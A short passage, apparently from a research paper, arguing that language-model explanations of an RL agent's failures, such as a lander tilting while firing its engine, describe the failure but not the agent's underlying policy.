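Accurate or not, these explanations describe the failure more than the policy. The models received the agent's actions and what happened next, but no data from inside its network and no results from altered scenes. For example, "The craft tilted too far while firing its main engine" may correctly describe a crash without showing whether the agent had relied on a spurious cue, learned from a badly designed reward or met a situation it could not handle.
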